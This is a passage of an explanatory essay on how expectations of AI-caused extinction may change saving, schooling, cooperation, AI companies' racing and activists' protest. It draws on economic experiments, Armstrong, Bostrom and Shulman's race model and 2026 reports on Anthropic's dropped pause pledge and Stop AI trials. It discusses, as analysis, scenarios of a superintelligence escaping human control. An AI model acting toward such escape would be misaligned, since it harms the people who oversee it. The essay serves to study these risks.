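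This tells us little about the 17% in Politico's poll, because bond prices reflect the beliefs of people with money to invest, and a believer with $2,000 in the bank barely affects them. Someone richer could act on the belief by borrowing for decades and spending the money now, but lenders limit how much they will lend and expect monthly repayments. As with a bet on extinction, she also can't collect a profit if she is right.

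High rates would be even harder to interpret. They could mean that investors fear extinction, expect a boom, or are competing for a share of AI wealth, as in Maresca's model, in which people save more. Rates could also rise because AI companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres. Economists can narrow this down by checking how bond yields move in the days around a major AI release. Even then, a fall in yields could mean that investors had become less afraid of extinction or less hopeful about growth.

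### $5 now or $500 after the end of the world

Harold Camping, a Christian radio host in California, predicted that the Rapture would happen on 21 May 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven that day, and everyone else would suffer on a ruined Earth until its destruction in October. If he was right, money would be useless to everyone after 21 May, so economists had an unusually good way to test whether his followers sincerely believed the prediction.

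For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues set up a table outside Camping's Bible study meetings on 8 and 15 May. For comparison, they went to a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco, whose members also expect Judgment Day but reject attempts to date it. The final sample had 23 of Camping's followers and 29 Adventists.

Each person saw 50 amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. A researcher then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, the researcher drew one of the 50 amounts at random. If the person had circled that amount, they received a cheque for it dated four weeks ahead. Otherwise, they received a $5 cheque they could cash immediately. Because people couldn't influence which amount was drawn, they did best by answering honestly. They also chose in private, so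 they had little to gain by trying to impress other members.

The median Adventist wanted at least $7 to wait rather than take $5 immediately, which is within the usual range for such experiments. Of Camping's 23 followers, 22 preferred the immediate $5 to any later amount below $500, and nearly all of them turned down even $500. The other would have waited for $200.

Augenblick and colleagues used the Adventists' answers to estimate how strongly the followers believed. If $7 in four weeks is worth $5 now, a dollar in four weeks is worth about 71 cents. If Camping's followers were otherwise equally impatient, someone who would take $5 over $500 must have put the chance that life would go on as normal at no more than

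5 ÷ (0.71 × 500) ≈ 1.4%.

That implies they gave the prophecy at least a 98.6% chance of being true. The Adventists' ordinary answers make it less likely that people misunderstood the task or distrusted the researchers' cheques.

This is strong evidence that people can be sincerely near-certain of the end of the world and let that belief guide a financial choice. Several followers also told the researchers that they were running down their bank accounts or making similar decisions. But the sample was small, and about half of those who volunteered dropped out after reading the consent form. The stakes were also small. Someone willing to wait for any amount above $5 could expect about $79 if the choice counted, and the researchers' ethics rules prevented them from offering much more.

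The researchers also tested whether people would give up the belief if it cost them more. They told some participants that their choice had a 50% chance of counting and others that it had a 6% chance. The followers' answers hardly differed between the two groups, but with so few people the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Camping's followers may have had a religious reason to refuse the later money. If they thought only complete faith would save them, betting against the prophecy might have seemed dangerous even to someone with doubts. People who expect AI to kill everyone don't have this reason, because they don't think they will be rewarded for being certain.

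The same experiment would probably fail with believers in AI catastrophe, because most of them have no date in mind. A hazard of 30% a year is only about 2.3% over four weeks. Someone who would otherwise want $7 to wait would want about $7.16, and a 16-cent difference is too small to detect in a sample of this size. The Adventists, who on average put the chance of Judgment Day in their lifetime at about 40%, still made ordinary choices about the next four weeks.

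A useful version of this experiment for AI would need much longer delays before payment. Someone who is 95% sure of extinction within ten years should want about 20 times as much money to wait ten years as an otherwise similar person who sees no risk. Even a smaller difference would be easier to detect over ten years than over a short delay, although answers would still vary a lot for other reasons. Growiec and Prettner cite a review in which the average adult's discount rate in experiments was about 33% a year, with very large uncertainty. Researchers would also have to convince participants that someone would still be around to pay them.

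### Fear of nuclear war and saving

During the Cold War, the economist Joel Slemrod studied whether fear of nuclear war affected national saving in the US. *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982) and its later journal version, *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986), added measures of how threatening nuclear war seemed at the time to a standard statistical model of US saving. Americans saved less when the threat seemed greater. The effect was large and statistically significant, but Slemrod didn't consider it conclusive. Something else that changed over the same decades, such as inflation, could explain it.

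*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compared 20 rich countries using Gallup surveys from 1981 to 1984. The net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where 10% more of the population thought a world war likely, after allowing for other influences on saving.

That is too large to come only from frightened people saving less. If national saving falls by 4.1% of income when the share of people who fear war rises by 10 percentage points, each additional fearful person has to cut saving by about 41% of an average income. Few people save close to that much, so most would have to borrow heavily or sell what they own. Fear might also have reduced saving among people who worried about war without thinking it likely. A more likely explanation is that the fearful countries differed in some other way that reduced saving, and such a difference is easy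 to miss with only 20 countries.

Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* compared individuals using US telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to be running down their savings than adding to them, and planned to save less. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

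This is the best of the nuclear studies for judging the effect of AI fears, because it links one person's fear to the same person's saving. It can't show which came first, since someone who has just lost money may become gloomier about everything, including war. Americans' personal saving rate fell during the 1990s, whereas it should have risen after the Cold War if fear had been a major influence. Other changes, such as rising share prices, may have outweighed any effect of feeling safer. Overall, the nuclear evidence suggests that fear of catastrophe reduces saving somewhat, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

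### Fear of losing work to AI

Economists usually expect people who fear unemployment to save more while they still can (*precautionary saving*). Fear of extinction should have the opposite effect, so a study that groups together everyone "worried about AI" could mix people who save more with people who save less. Both available studies are about work, and their results conflict.

*How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) uses national surveys of US household heads from December 2024 and December 2025. Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about eight percentage points more likely than similar workers without that fear to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year.

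That is the reverse of precautionary saving. Researchers at the Boston Fed suggest that worried workers may already have been short of money, or expected to be soon. Other results support this. In 2025, 35% of those who could afford less than the year before expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of those who could afford the same. Worried workers over 45 were 21 percentage points more likely to expect this than younger workers who weren't worried, perhaps because younger people had less to cut back.

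The overall share of workers who expected to save less rose from 11% to 21% between the two surveys, but fear of AI can explain little of that rise. Only about one worker in ten feared losing their job to AI in 2025. If each of those workers was eight percentage points more likely to expect to save less, that would add less than one point to the overall share (0.10 × 8 = 0.8).

In *Threats of AI?*, Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi found that workers in Luxembourg who saw more risk from AI and other new technology contributed more to voluntary pension plans. The increase came mainly from people in less stable jobs. They tried to establish cause and effect with *instrumental variables*, a method that relies on a factor that changes how much risk people see but affects their saving in no other way. If the factor does affect saving in another way, the method gives the wrong answer.

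The results may conflict because the studies measured different things. The Americans predicted their total saving over the next year, while the Luxembourg study looked at pension contributions. A worker could pay more into a pension and still save less overall. Workers in Luxembourg may also have had more money to spare than the Americans.

Neither result shows how fear of extinction affects saving. To separate it from fear of unemployment, a pollster could ask the same people how likely they are to lose their work to AI, how likely humanity is to go extinct and when, and how much they put into their pension last year. Comparing people who have only one of these fears with people who have neither would show how each fear affects saving. People who have both might save about as much as everyone else, because expecting to be poor could lead them to save more and expecting to die could lead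 them to save less.

### Education and children

Education takes time and money now and mostly pays off later, so it is less attractive to people who expect a catastrophe soon. Suppose a four-year degree costs $100,000 in fees and lost wages and then raises a graduate's pay by $20,000 a year for 40 years. At the ordinary discount rate of 3%, the extra pay is worth about $413,000 today. At 10%, the rate for someone who sees an even chance of extinction within ten years, it is worth about $132,000, so the degree still pays. At 33%, the rate for someone who is 95% sure of extinction within ten years, the extra pay is worth only about $16,000, far less than the degree costs.

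A school-leaver with a substantial but moderate fear of AI could therefore reasonably go to university, while one who was almost certain that catastrophe would come soon would need other reasons to go, such as enjoying the degree. Shorter courses are less affected, because a six-month course that leads straight to a better job could pay for itself within a couple of years.

The evidence on AI and training again concerns jobs. The University of Oxford's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain* describes a survey of 18,000 workers in 16 countries, in which 30% feared losing their job to technology and those who felt at higher risk were more willing to retrain. These workers expect to need an income in the future, so the finding may not apply to people who expect extinction. Workers may also say they are willing to retrain without ever signing up for a course.

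Some people who expect AI to kill everyone have told journalists that they stopped saving for retirement or left university. These accounts show that the belief can change people's plans, but not how often it does. Reporters look for people who have done something drastic, so they are less likely to write about believers who keep paying into a pension. People who leave university over AI may also have had other reasons, such as a job offer from a company or campaign group that works on it.

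The effect on having children is harder to predict, even in theory. A couple who see an even chance of extinction per decade would give a baby born today about a 29% chance of reaching 18 (0.5^1.8 ≈ 0.29). If they put the risk at 95% per decade, the chance falls to about one in 220. Some couples would decide it was wrong to have a child who would probably die young. Others might think a short happy life was worth having, or want children sooner because they expected to have less time with them. Growiec and Prettner take the birth rate as fixed, so their model can't predict which response would be more common.

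To find out whether fear of AI catastrophe leads people to have fewer children, researchers could ask young adults now how likely they think extinction is and count their children ten years later, comparing people of the same age, income and relationship status. This would give a better answer than asking people why they have no children, because someone who can't afford a home or hasn't found a partner might also mention AI. The study would have to continue beyond ten years, since some people who put off having children because of AI may change their minds if no catastrophe has happened.

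## Cooperation and rule-following when people expect an end

Keeping a promise, like saving, means giving something up now for a benefit later, when other people return the favour. Someone who doubts there will be a future therefore has less reason to do it. In theory, near certainty of catastrophe should make people less cooperative as well as less thrifty. But the theory has large exceptions, and the little evidence available shows no sign of a general breakdown in cooperation.

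### When future dealings keep people honest

Suppose two farmers agree to help each other with the harvest every autumn. If both keep the agreement, each makes $6,000 after $4,000 in costs. If neither does, each makes $5,000. A farmer who accepts help and then stays at home avoids the costs and makes $10,000, while the neighbour, who lost time on someone else's crop, makes nothing. In any single year, each farmer does better by staying at home, whatever the other does, but if both stay at home, they make less than if both had helped. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma* and label its four payoffs T for temptation (10, in thousands of dollars), R for the reward from cooperating (6), P for the punishment when both cheat (5) and S for the sucker's payoff (0).

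The agreement can survive if the farmers expect to go on dealing with each other. Suppose each helps until the other fails to turn up, and never helps again after that. Let δ (delta) be the value to a farmer of a dollar from the next harvest, compared with a dollar from this one. Helping every year is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings in T once and P every year afterwards. Helping is at least as good if

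R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is (10 − 6)/(10 − 5) = 0.8, so the agreement can last if a dollar next year is worth at least 80 cents today.

δ combines ordinary discounting, which might make next year's dollar worth 96 cents, with the *continuation probability*, the chance that the same two people will deal with each other again. If a farmer believes there is a 95% chance of extinction within ten years, with the same risk each year, her estimated chance of reaching the next harvest is 74% (0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74). Her δ is 0.96 × 0.74 ≈ 0.71, which is too low, so she should stay at home.

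If the two dealt with each other monthly for the same payoffs, δ would be 0.71^(1/12) ≈ 0.97, well above the threshold. The table shows δ for several beliefs.

| Belief about extinction | δ for yearly dealings | δ for monthly dealings |
|---|---|---|
| No risk | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 95% within a century | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 50% within ten years | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 95% within ten years | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Even the most pessimistic person in the table can sustain cooperation with anyone she deals with at least every eight months or so, which includes most colleagues, neighbours and local shopkeepers. The belief should do more damage to rare, high-stakes dealings, such as a supplier's offer of a discount this year in return for an order next year.

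Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each farmer may doubt that the other will turn up. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, describe a stricter test. It asks whether cooperating is still the better choice when the other person is equally likely to cooperate conditionally or to cheat every time. For the farmers, this raises the threshold to

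(T − R + P − S)/(T − S) = (4 + 5)/10 = 0.9.

An even chance of extinction within ten years gives a δ of 0.896, just short of that. Doubt about whether others will cooperate can also affect people who don't hold the belief. A farmer who sees no risk of extinction may stay at home because she thinks her neighbour expects the world to end and won't help her.

A known end date is worse for cooperation than an uncertain one. If two farmers who help each other at harvest know that the tenth harvest will be the last, neither has a reason to help in the tenth year, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to help in the ninth year either, and the same reasoning works back to the first. In theory, followers of a dated prophecy such as Camping's face this problem, but most people who expect AI to kill everyone don't, because they have no exact date in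 mind.

### Games that may end at any time

Economists have tested this theory by paying people to play prisoner's dilemmas that can stop after any round. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* reported results from 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In some sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. In others, everyone knew the number of rounds in advance. Dal Bó matched that number to the average length of the games with a die, so that any difference would come from the uncertain ending, not the length. No two students played more than one game together.

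After some practice, the students cooperated 9% of the time in single-round games, 27% when there was a one-in-two chance of another round and about 38% when the chance was three in four. The next table compares games with a three-in-four chance of continuing with games of exactly four rounds.

| Share cooperating | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-in-four chance of another round | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
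| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

When students knew that the fourth round was the last, they cooperated in that round about as rarely as in a single-round game. A third of them still cooperated in the first round, although the theory predicts that nobody would.

The results also fit the formula in a finer test. Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs, with thresholds of about 0.54 and 0.45. With a 0.5 chance of another round, cooperation should be possible only under the second set. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second.

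Dal Bó and Fréchette later pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. By the seventh game, 49% cooperated in the first round when the payoffs and the chance of another round met the basic threshold for cooperation, compared with 14% when they didn't. Meeting the stricter threshold raised the figure only to 56%, which means that many people cheat even when cooperation would earn them more.

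Experienced players responded more strongly to the chance of future rounds. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising the continuation probability from about 10% to 90% increased cooperation from 49% to 62% among people playing their first game, but from 20% to 81% among those playing their fifteenth. Participants seem to learn how much possible future rounds matter by playing several games to the end. People cannot practise for human extinction in this way, so those who come to expect it may respond more like the beginners, whose behaviour changed only a little. The games also had small stakes, and the players knew that their lives would carry on as normal when a game ended.

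### Paying to prevent a shared disaster

Believing in a coming catastrophe can make people more cooperative when, unlike the farmers, they can prevent it by working together, because they gain less from cheating. A country is no longer tempted to ignore a climate agreement if it expects to suffer a disaster as a result. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) describes how fear of a dangerous threshold can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a *coordination game*, in which each side wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs.

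Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, simulated a disaster of this kind in the laboratory. They put students in groups of six, gave each student €40, and let them pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the group's fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, each student lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

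A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a group that reached the target went home with €20. One who paid nothing in a group that failed could expect, on average, €4 if the risk of loss was 90%, €20 if it was 50% and €36 if it was 10%. Paying was clearly worthwhile only at 90%. Five of ten groups reached the target at that risk, compared with one of ten at 50% and none at 10%. The threat of a likely loss helped, but half of the high-risk groups still failed, even though all their members stood to gain by reaching the target.

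These students knew that paying enough would remove the danger. A fatalist about AI doesn't believe that. Suppose a student thought there would be a 90% chance of losing everything even if the group reached €120. Paying €20 would leave her with an expected €2, compared with €4 if she paid nothing.

People also need to know how much collective action is enough to avoid catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups could almost always avoid a simulated catastrophe if they knew where the threshold was, even when they didn't know how bad the damage would be. When the threshold itself was uncertain, collective action collapsed. A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), found that cooperation depended heavily on the size of this uncertainty. Theory predicts that groups will succeed while the uncertainty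 is small and fail once it passes a certain size.

When the threshold is uncertain, people can hope that the group has already done enough or suspect that it never will, and either belief gives them a reason to keep their money. Even so, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

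Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to become before people lose control of it, and estimates of this threshold differ far more than they would for a well-studied climate risk. Near certainty about the outcome therefore provides only one of the two conditions that helped in the laboratory. Governments could agree on a limit of their own, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training a system. But a company that went slightly over that limit would have no particular reason to expect disaster, as it would with a known threshold, so governments would have to deter violations with inspections and penalties.

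*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which groups did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Committed free riders ignored these messages, but cooperative players became less likely to give up when the group fell behind. This suggests campaigners may gain more by encouraging people who already want to prevent a catastrophe than by trying to win over those who don't.

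### The last weeks of an online world

Laboratory games last about an hour, and the players have little to lose. In *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017) studied players who had put weeks into a test version of the online game ArcheAge, which ran in South Korea from December 2011 to February 2012. The full records cover about 81,000 people and some 275 million actions. The company running the game was going to delete every character, house and coin when the test ended, so a player who robbed or killed others in the last few days had no future penalty to fear.

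Kang and colleagues found no general breakdown of order. Killing characters of one's own race, which the game treated as murder, became more common relative to permitted combat in roughly the last third of the test. But only 334 players committed murder in the final two weeks. Some of them had been killing throughout the test, while one group killed far more at the end than before. Players sent more messages on their last day, exchanged more items and formed more small groups. The mood of conversations in the social channels stayed level or became slightly happier.

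However, players largely stopped investing in their characters. They completed fewer quests and put less effort into making their characters stronger, which fits the theory that people save less when they expect no future. Kang and colleagues had also expected a rush to spend money that would soon be worthless, but found none. They suggest that players needed time to enjoy what they bought, so they had no reason to wait for the last week.

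The most useful comparison is with players who quit early, who also faced no later penalties but were leaving a world that would continue without them. When Kang and colleagues ranked the actions that typically increased on a player's last day, killing other players came sixth among those who quit early and 48th among those who stayed until the end. Having no future in the game therefore didn't by itself make people attack each other. Players who shared the ending with everyone else, and perhaps with friends, mostly kept to the usual norms. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, since people who quit early had often lost interest in the game, while those who stayed presumably liked it.

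This is weak evidence about real catastrophes. The players survived, many had probably seen earlier test versions end the same way, and they could look forward to the finished game. Someone who expects to die has stronger reasons than these players had for both kindness and recklessness. Still, the study measured what tens of thousands of people did, rather than what they said they would do, and it counts against the idea that social norms collapse as soon as people stop fearing future punishment.

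### Pandemic rules and ordinary laws

COVID-19 let researchers study whether people who expect the end of the world follow official advice. Resnicow, Bacon and colleagues (2021), in *Novel Predictors of COVID-19 Protective Behaviors Among US Adults*, surveyed 1,074 people from an opt-in panel in May 2020. They asked how strongly people agreed that the pandemic was a sign of the coming apocalypse, Jesus's return and the rapture. They also asked how often people stayed at home, wore a mask, kept their distance, avoided gatherings and kept their hands clean.

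People who believed more strongly in the apocalypse reported slightly less protective behaviour. The correlation was −0.09, so the belief accounted for less than 1% of the variation in that behaviour. On a scale from 5 to 25, the less convinced half of the sample averaged 20.6 and the more convinced half 19.5. When the researchers adjusted for age, politics, religiosity and other characteristics, both halves averaged 20.1.

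The adjustment also covered two attitudes that often went with belief in the apocalypse: dislike of being told what to do and belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Both were much more strongly linked to ignoring the advice (correlations of −0.38 and −0.32). Resnicow and colleagues still conclude that people who see the pandemic as a sign of the end are less likely to protect themselves and others, but their adjusted figures don't support this for the five behaviours combined.

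Trips from home are an exception. After adjustment, the more convinced half made 7.1 trips a week and the rest made 5.9. The roughly one in ten who agreed most strongly made 11, although they reported slightly more protective behaviour than the sample average. The survey counted trips to work, to the pharmacy and to help vulnerable people as well as visits to friends, so people who made many trips were not necessarily breaking the rules.

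The survey has another weakness as evidence about people who fear AI. All three of its statements about the apocalypse are religious or close to it, and Resnicow and colleagues suggest that believers may take fewer precautions because they look forward to the rapture, a reason that wouldn't apply to someone who expects a machine to kill everyone.

*The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs* reports six studies of an attitude closer to secular fatalism, the belief that the world is fixed and people can't do much to change it. In the first study, of 181 Americans in March 2021, people who believed this more strongly had changed their behaviour less during the pandemic (correlation −0.20) and were less willing to be vaccinated (−0.28). They also gave up sooner on a dull task that earned money for a COVID-19 relief fund.

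Targeting this belief did not change people's intentions in four later experiments, even with an imaginary pandemic, stronger persuasion and a larger sample. The last study tested the opposite explanation, that people who ignore the rules excuse themselves by coming to see the world as fixed. Participants imagined either following or breaking the rules, but their beliefs about the world did not change.

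None of these studies measured belief in AI catastrophe or whether people obey ordinary laws, such as by paying their taxes. So they can't show whether someone who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone is more likely to break the law.

In theory, expecting catastrophe should weaken rule-following mainly where punishment is slow. Suppose a man can save $1,000 by cheating on his taxes, with a 40% chance of a $3,000 penalty three years later. At an ordinary discount factor of 0.96 a year, the expected penalty is equivalent to losing about $1,060 today (0.4 × 3,000 × 0.96³), which is more than he would save. If he also sees a 95% chance of extinction within ten years, that figure falls to about $430, and cheating becomes worthwhile for him. But a parking fine arrives within weeks, so the belief should make almost no difference to where he parks.

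Even for taxes, this calculation probably overstates the effect. Most people don't work out the odds of getting caught each time they obey a law. They obey out of habit, because they think the law is fair, or because they don't want to be cheats, and none of these motives depends on the world still existing in ten years. The ArcheAge players kept to most of their norms after the penalties no longer mattered. People who break the law to stop AI are different, because they have a reason to break it beyond expecting to escape punishment.

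### Why a frightened company may still race

Like the farmers, AI developers are tempted to take advantage of a rival's restraint, and like Milinski's students, they could all lose everything if too few hold back. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013. In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (all precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus its safety level wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level, so a level of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

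The result depends on the leader's advantage, Δ, and the hostility between teams, *e*. A team with a lead of 0.3 can take 0.3 of the full precautions and still draw level with a rival that takes none. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, while at *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. If the leader takes precautions *s*, the rival can overtake only by taking no more than *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of a safe victory. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. It will hold back if (1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, so the most the leader can afford is

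*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader takes 0.3 of the full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If *e* falls to 0.5, the leader takes 0.6 of them, and the chance falls to 40%. If *e* is 0.3 or lower, the leader takes every precaution.

Everyone in this model agrees that an AI built without precautions would certainly cause disaster. We can isolate the effect of this belief by having both teams put the probability at *d* instead and solving the model again. The leader can always take precautions equal to its lead, Δ, because no rival could then overtake it. It can go up to Δ/*e* − (1 − *d*)/*d* if that is higher. The table shows the precautions a leader with an advantage of 0.3 would take.

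| Both teams' estimate of disaster without precautions | Losing is as bad as disaster (*e* = 1) | Losing is half as bad (*e* = 0.5) | Losing is 30% as bad (*e* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

When teams see losing the race as being as bad as disaster, becoming more afraid of the technology does not change their behaviour. The leader already takes every precaution its lead allows, and the rival would overtake it if it took more. When the teams care less about who wins, the same fear slows the race considerably, because the rival would rather lose to a careful leader than win with a dangerous system. Persuading companies that AI is dangerous may therefore achieve little unless they also mind less if someone else builds it.

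Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more information can make the race more dangerous. A team that learns its rival is close behind knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead. This is a problem for proposals to make companies more open with each other, although openness about precautions might have a different effect from openness about capability.

A company may also race because it thinks that it would be more careful than its rivals. Suppose it puts the risk from its own system at *a* and the risk from a rival's at *b*, and expects the rival to go ahead with probability *q* if it pauses. Assume also that the company would otherwise finish first, and that there is no catastrophe if both stop. Pausing then makes the world safer only if

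*q* × *b* < *a*.

With *a* at 10% and *b* at 20%, the company should pause only if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to carry on. The threshold is the same if both risks are ten times smaller, at 1% and 2%. Being more worried doesn't change this threshold if the company still thinks its rival is twice as dangerous.

Near certainty of catastrophe weakens the case for building before a rival does, because two risks close to 100% can't differ much. If a company puts its own risk at 95% and the rival's at 99%, pausing is safer unless the company is more than 96% sure the rival will go ahead. "Better us than them" is a reasonable argument only for people who think they have a fair chance of building the system safely. This may be why someone like Hubinger, whose warning fell well short of near certainty, can work at an AI company, while Yudkowsky and Soares want everyone to stop. A company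 might also argue "better us than them" in bad faith, since it gives a moral reason for doing what is already profitable.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Expectations about rivals can lead a company to abandon a commitment to stop, as happened at Anthropic. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company pledged to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

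Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped to put safeguards in place while others went ahead without them. In terms of the inequality above, it expected *q* to be high and *b* to be greater than *a*. The AI news site Transformer took a bleaker view and titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses*.

The new condition closely resembles the leader's position in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. But a pledge that depends on having a lead protects least when the race is tightest. If two companies are level and both follow this rule, neither has to stop, even if both think the next system could kill everyone. The old pledge, by contrast, would have applied whatever rivals did, so it gave them no reason to hold back and might have let a less careful company take the lead.

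The farmers' agreement has a different condition, that each helps as long as the other does. AI companies could similarly promise to pause if the others pause, and Amodei's call in September for the leading US companies to slow down together was closer to this. Someone who wants a joint slowdown but won't stop alone isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a rival poses much less risk if it has agreed to stop too. The change of policy also doesn't show how afraid Anthropic's leaders were. They could have dropped the pledge because they feared what a careless rival would build, because they would have lost customers by pausing, or for both reasons.

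Companies that agreed to slow down together would need to detect cheating quickly. With yearly inspections, a company could race for months before anyone responded. With monthly inspections, even a company that saw a 95% chance of extinction within ten years would have a δ of about 0.97, and the threat of others resuming work could deter it from cheating. This works only if no company can win outright between inspections. If a month of secret work were enough to produce superintelligence, the company that did it would have nothing to fear from its rivals' response, and the others, knowing this, would have little reason to trust the agreement.

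## Resignation, protest and violence

In 2026 a researcher left Anthropic before he could collect his shares, and a court sentenced a former college professor to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse a third person of trying to kill OpenAI's chief executive. All three had warned of human extinction or belonged to a group that does. Very few people give up money or risk jail over AI, and those who do aren't necessarily the most certain of catastrophe.

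### Why one researcher left and another stayed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He resigned on 8 September, after four months at Anthropic. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that staff must stay for six months before their shares become theirs to keep. Coxon told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

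This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which would probably lose value if governments acted on what he said. The sacrifice was real even if his timetable was right. Fortune reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so someone who expected the world to end in 2030 could have hoped for several years in which to spend the money.

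But a sacrifice doesn't show how likely the person making it thinks catastrophe is. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that his work will help to kill everyone has ample reason to give up a well-paid job, and so does one who thinks the chance is 95%. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He feared a system that improves itself faster than anyone can supervise it.

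He also asked for measures that make sense only if people can still prevent a catastrophe. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he wanted AI companies to coordinate more and thought it might even be necessary to temporarily pause improving their models.

Hubinger publicly agreed with him but kept his job at Anthropic. He wrote that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for solving alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend) in a superintelligence. The two had similar fears, so they probably chose differently because they disagreed about what a worried person can achieve inside the company. A fearful safety researcher has a reason to stay if he thinks his work makes the company's systems less dangerous, but a reason to leave if he thinks it mainly helps the company build them faster.

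Coxon's complaint was mostly about the future. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. He also thought people in the industry were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI or China and used that fear to justify pressing ahead. By his account, Anthropic's staff understand the danger and believe nobody else will act responsibly, which is the "better us than them" argument.

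His departure can't have slowed Anthropic much, since a large company can replace one researcher, and its effect came from the publicity. Public resignations are a poor guide to how many insiders share the fear, because reporters rarely hear about researchers who leave quietly or turn down job offers.

Signing a letter takes much less commitment than resigning. More than 1,100 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by AI staff, when it appeared in July 2026. As with the 2023 statement on extinction, people could sign it however likely they thought catastrophe was. The request in its title, to pace the development of the most advanced systems, would also appeal to someone worried mainly about hacking or unemployment. A person who is nearly certain of catastrophe might refuse to sign, believing that a slower race would still end in disaster. The number of signatures therefore indicates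 how widely insiders want more caution, but not how many are nearly certain of catastrophe.

### Protest and the courts

Some people outside the companies have protested. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, uses petitions and public education and rules out violence, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). Stop AI, a smaller group based near San Francisco, demands a permanent international ban and is willing to break the law nonviolently. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that police have arrested several members at blockades and other protests since 2024, and that one member held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in autumn 2025.

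One of these blockades led to the first trial of a Stop AI member in San Francisco. On 22 February 2025, protesters chained the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting on the public pavement a few feet away, but prosecutors said they refused to move (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026). In 2026 a jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, 68, of trespassing, unlawful assembly, refusing to disperse and interfering with a business.

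The judge then dismissed the business charge over free speech concerns and sentenced her to 14 days in jail. Her lawyer expected her to serve seven, since each day in jail earns credit for two. The judge also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer planned to challenge the stay-away order.

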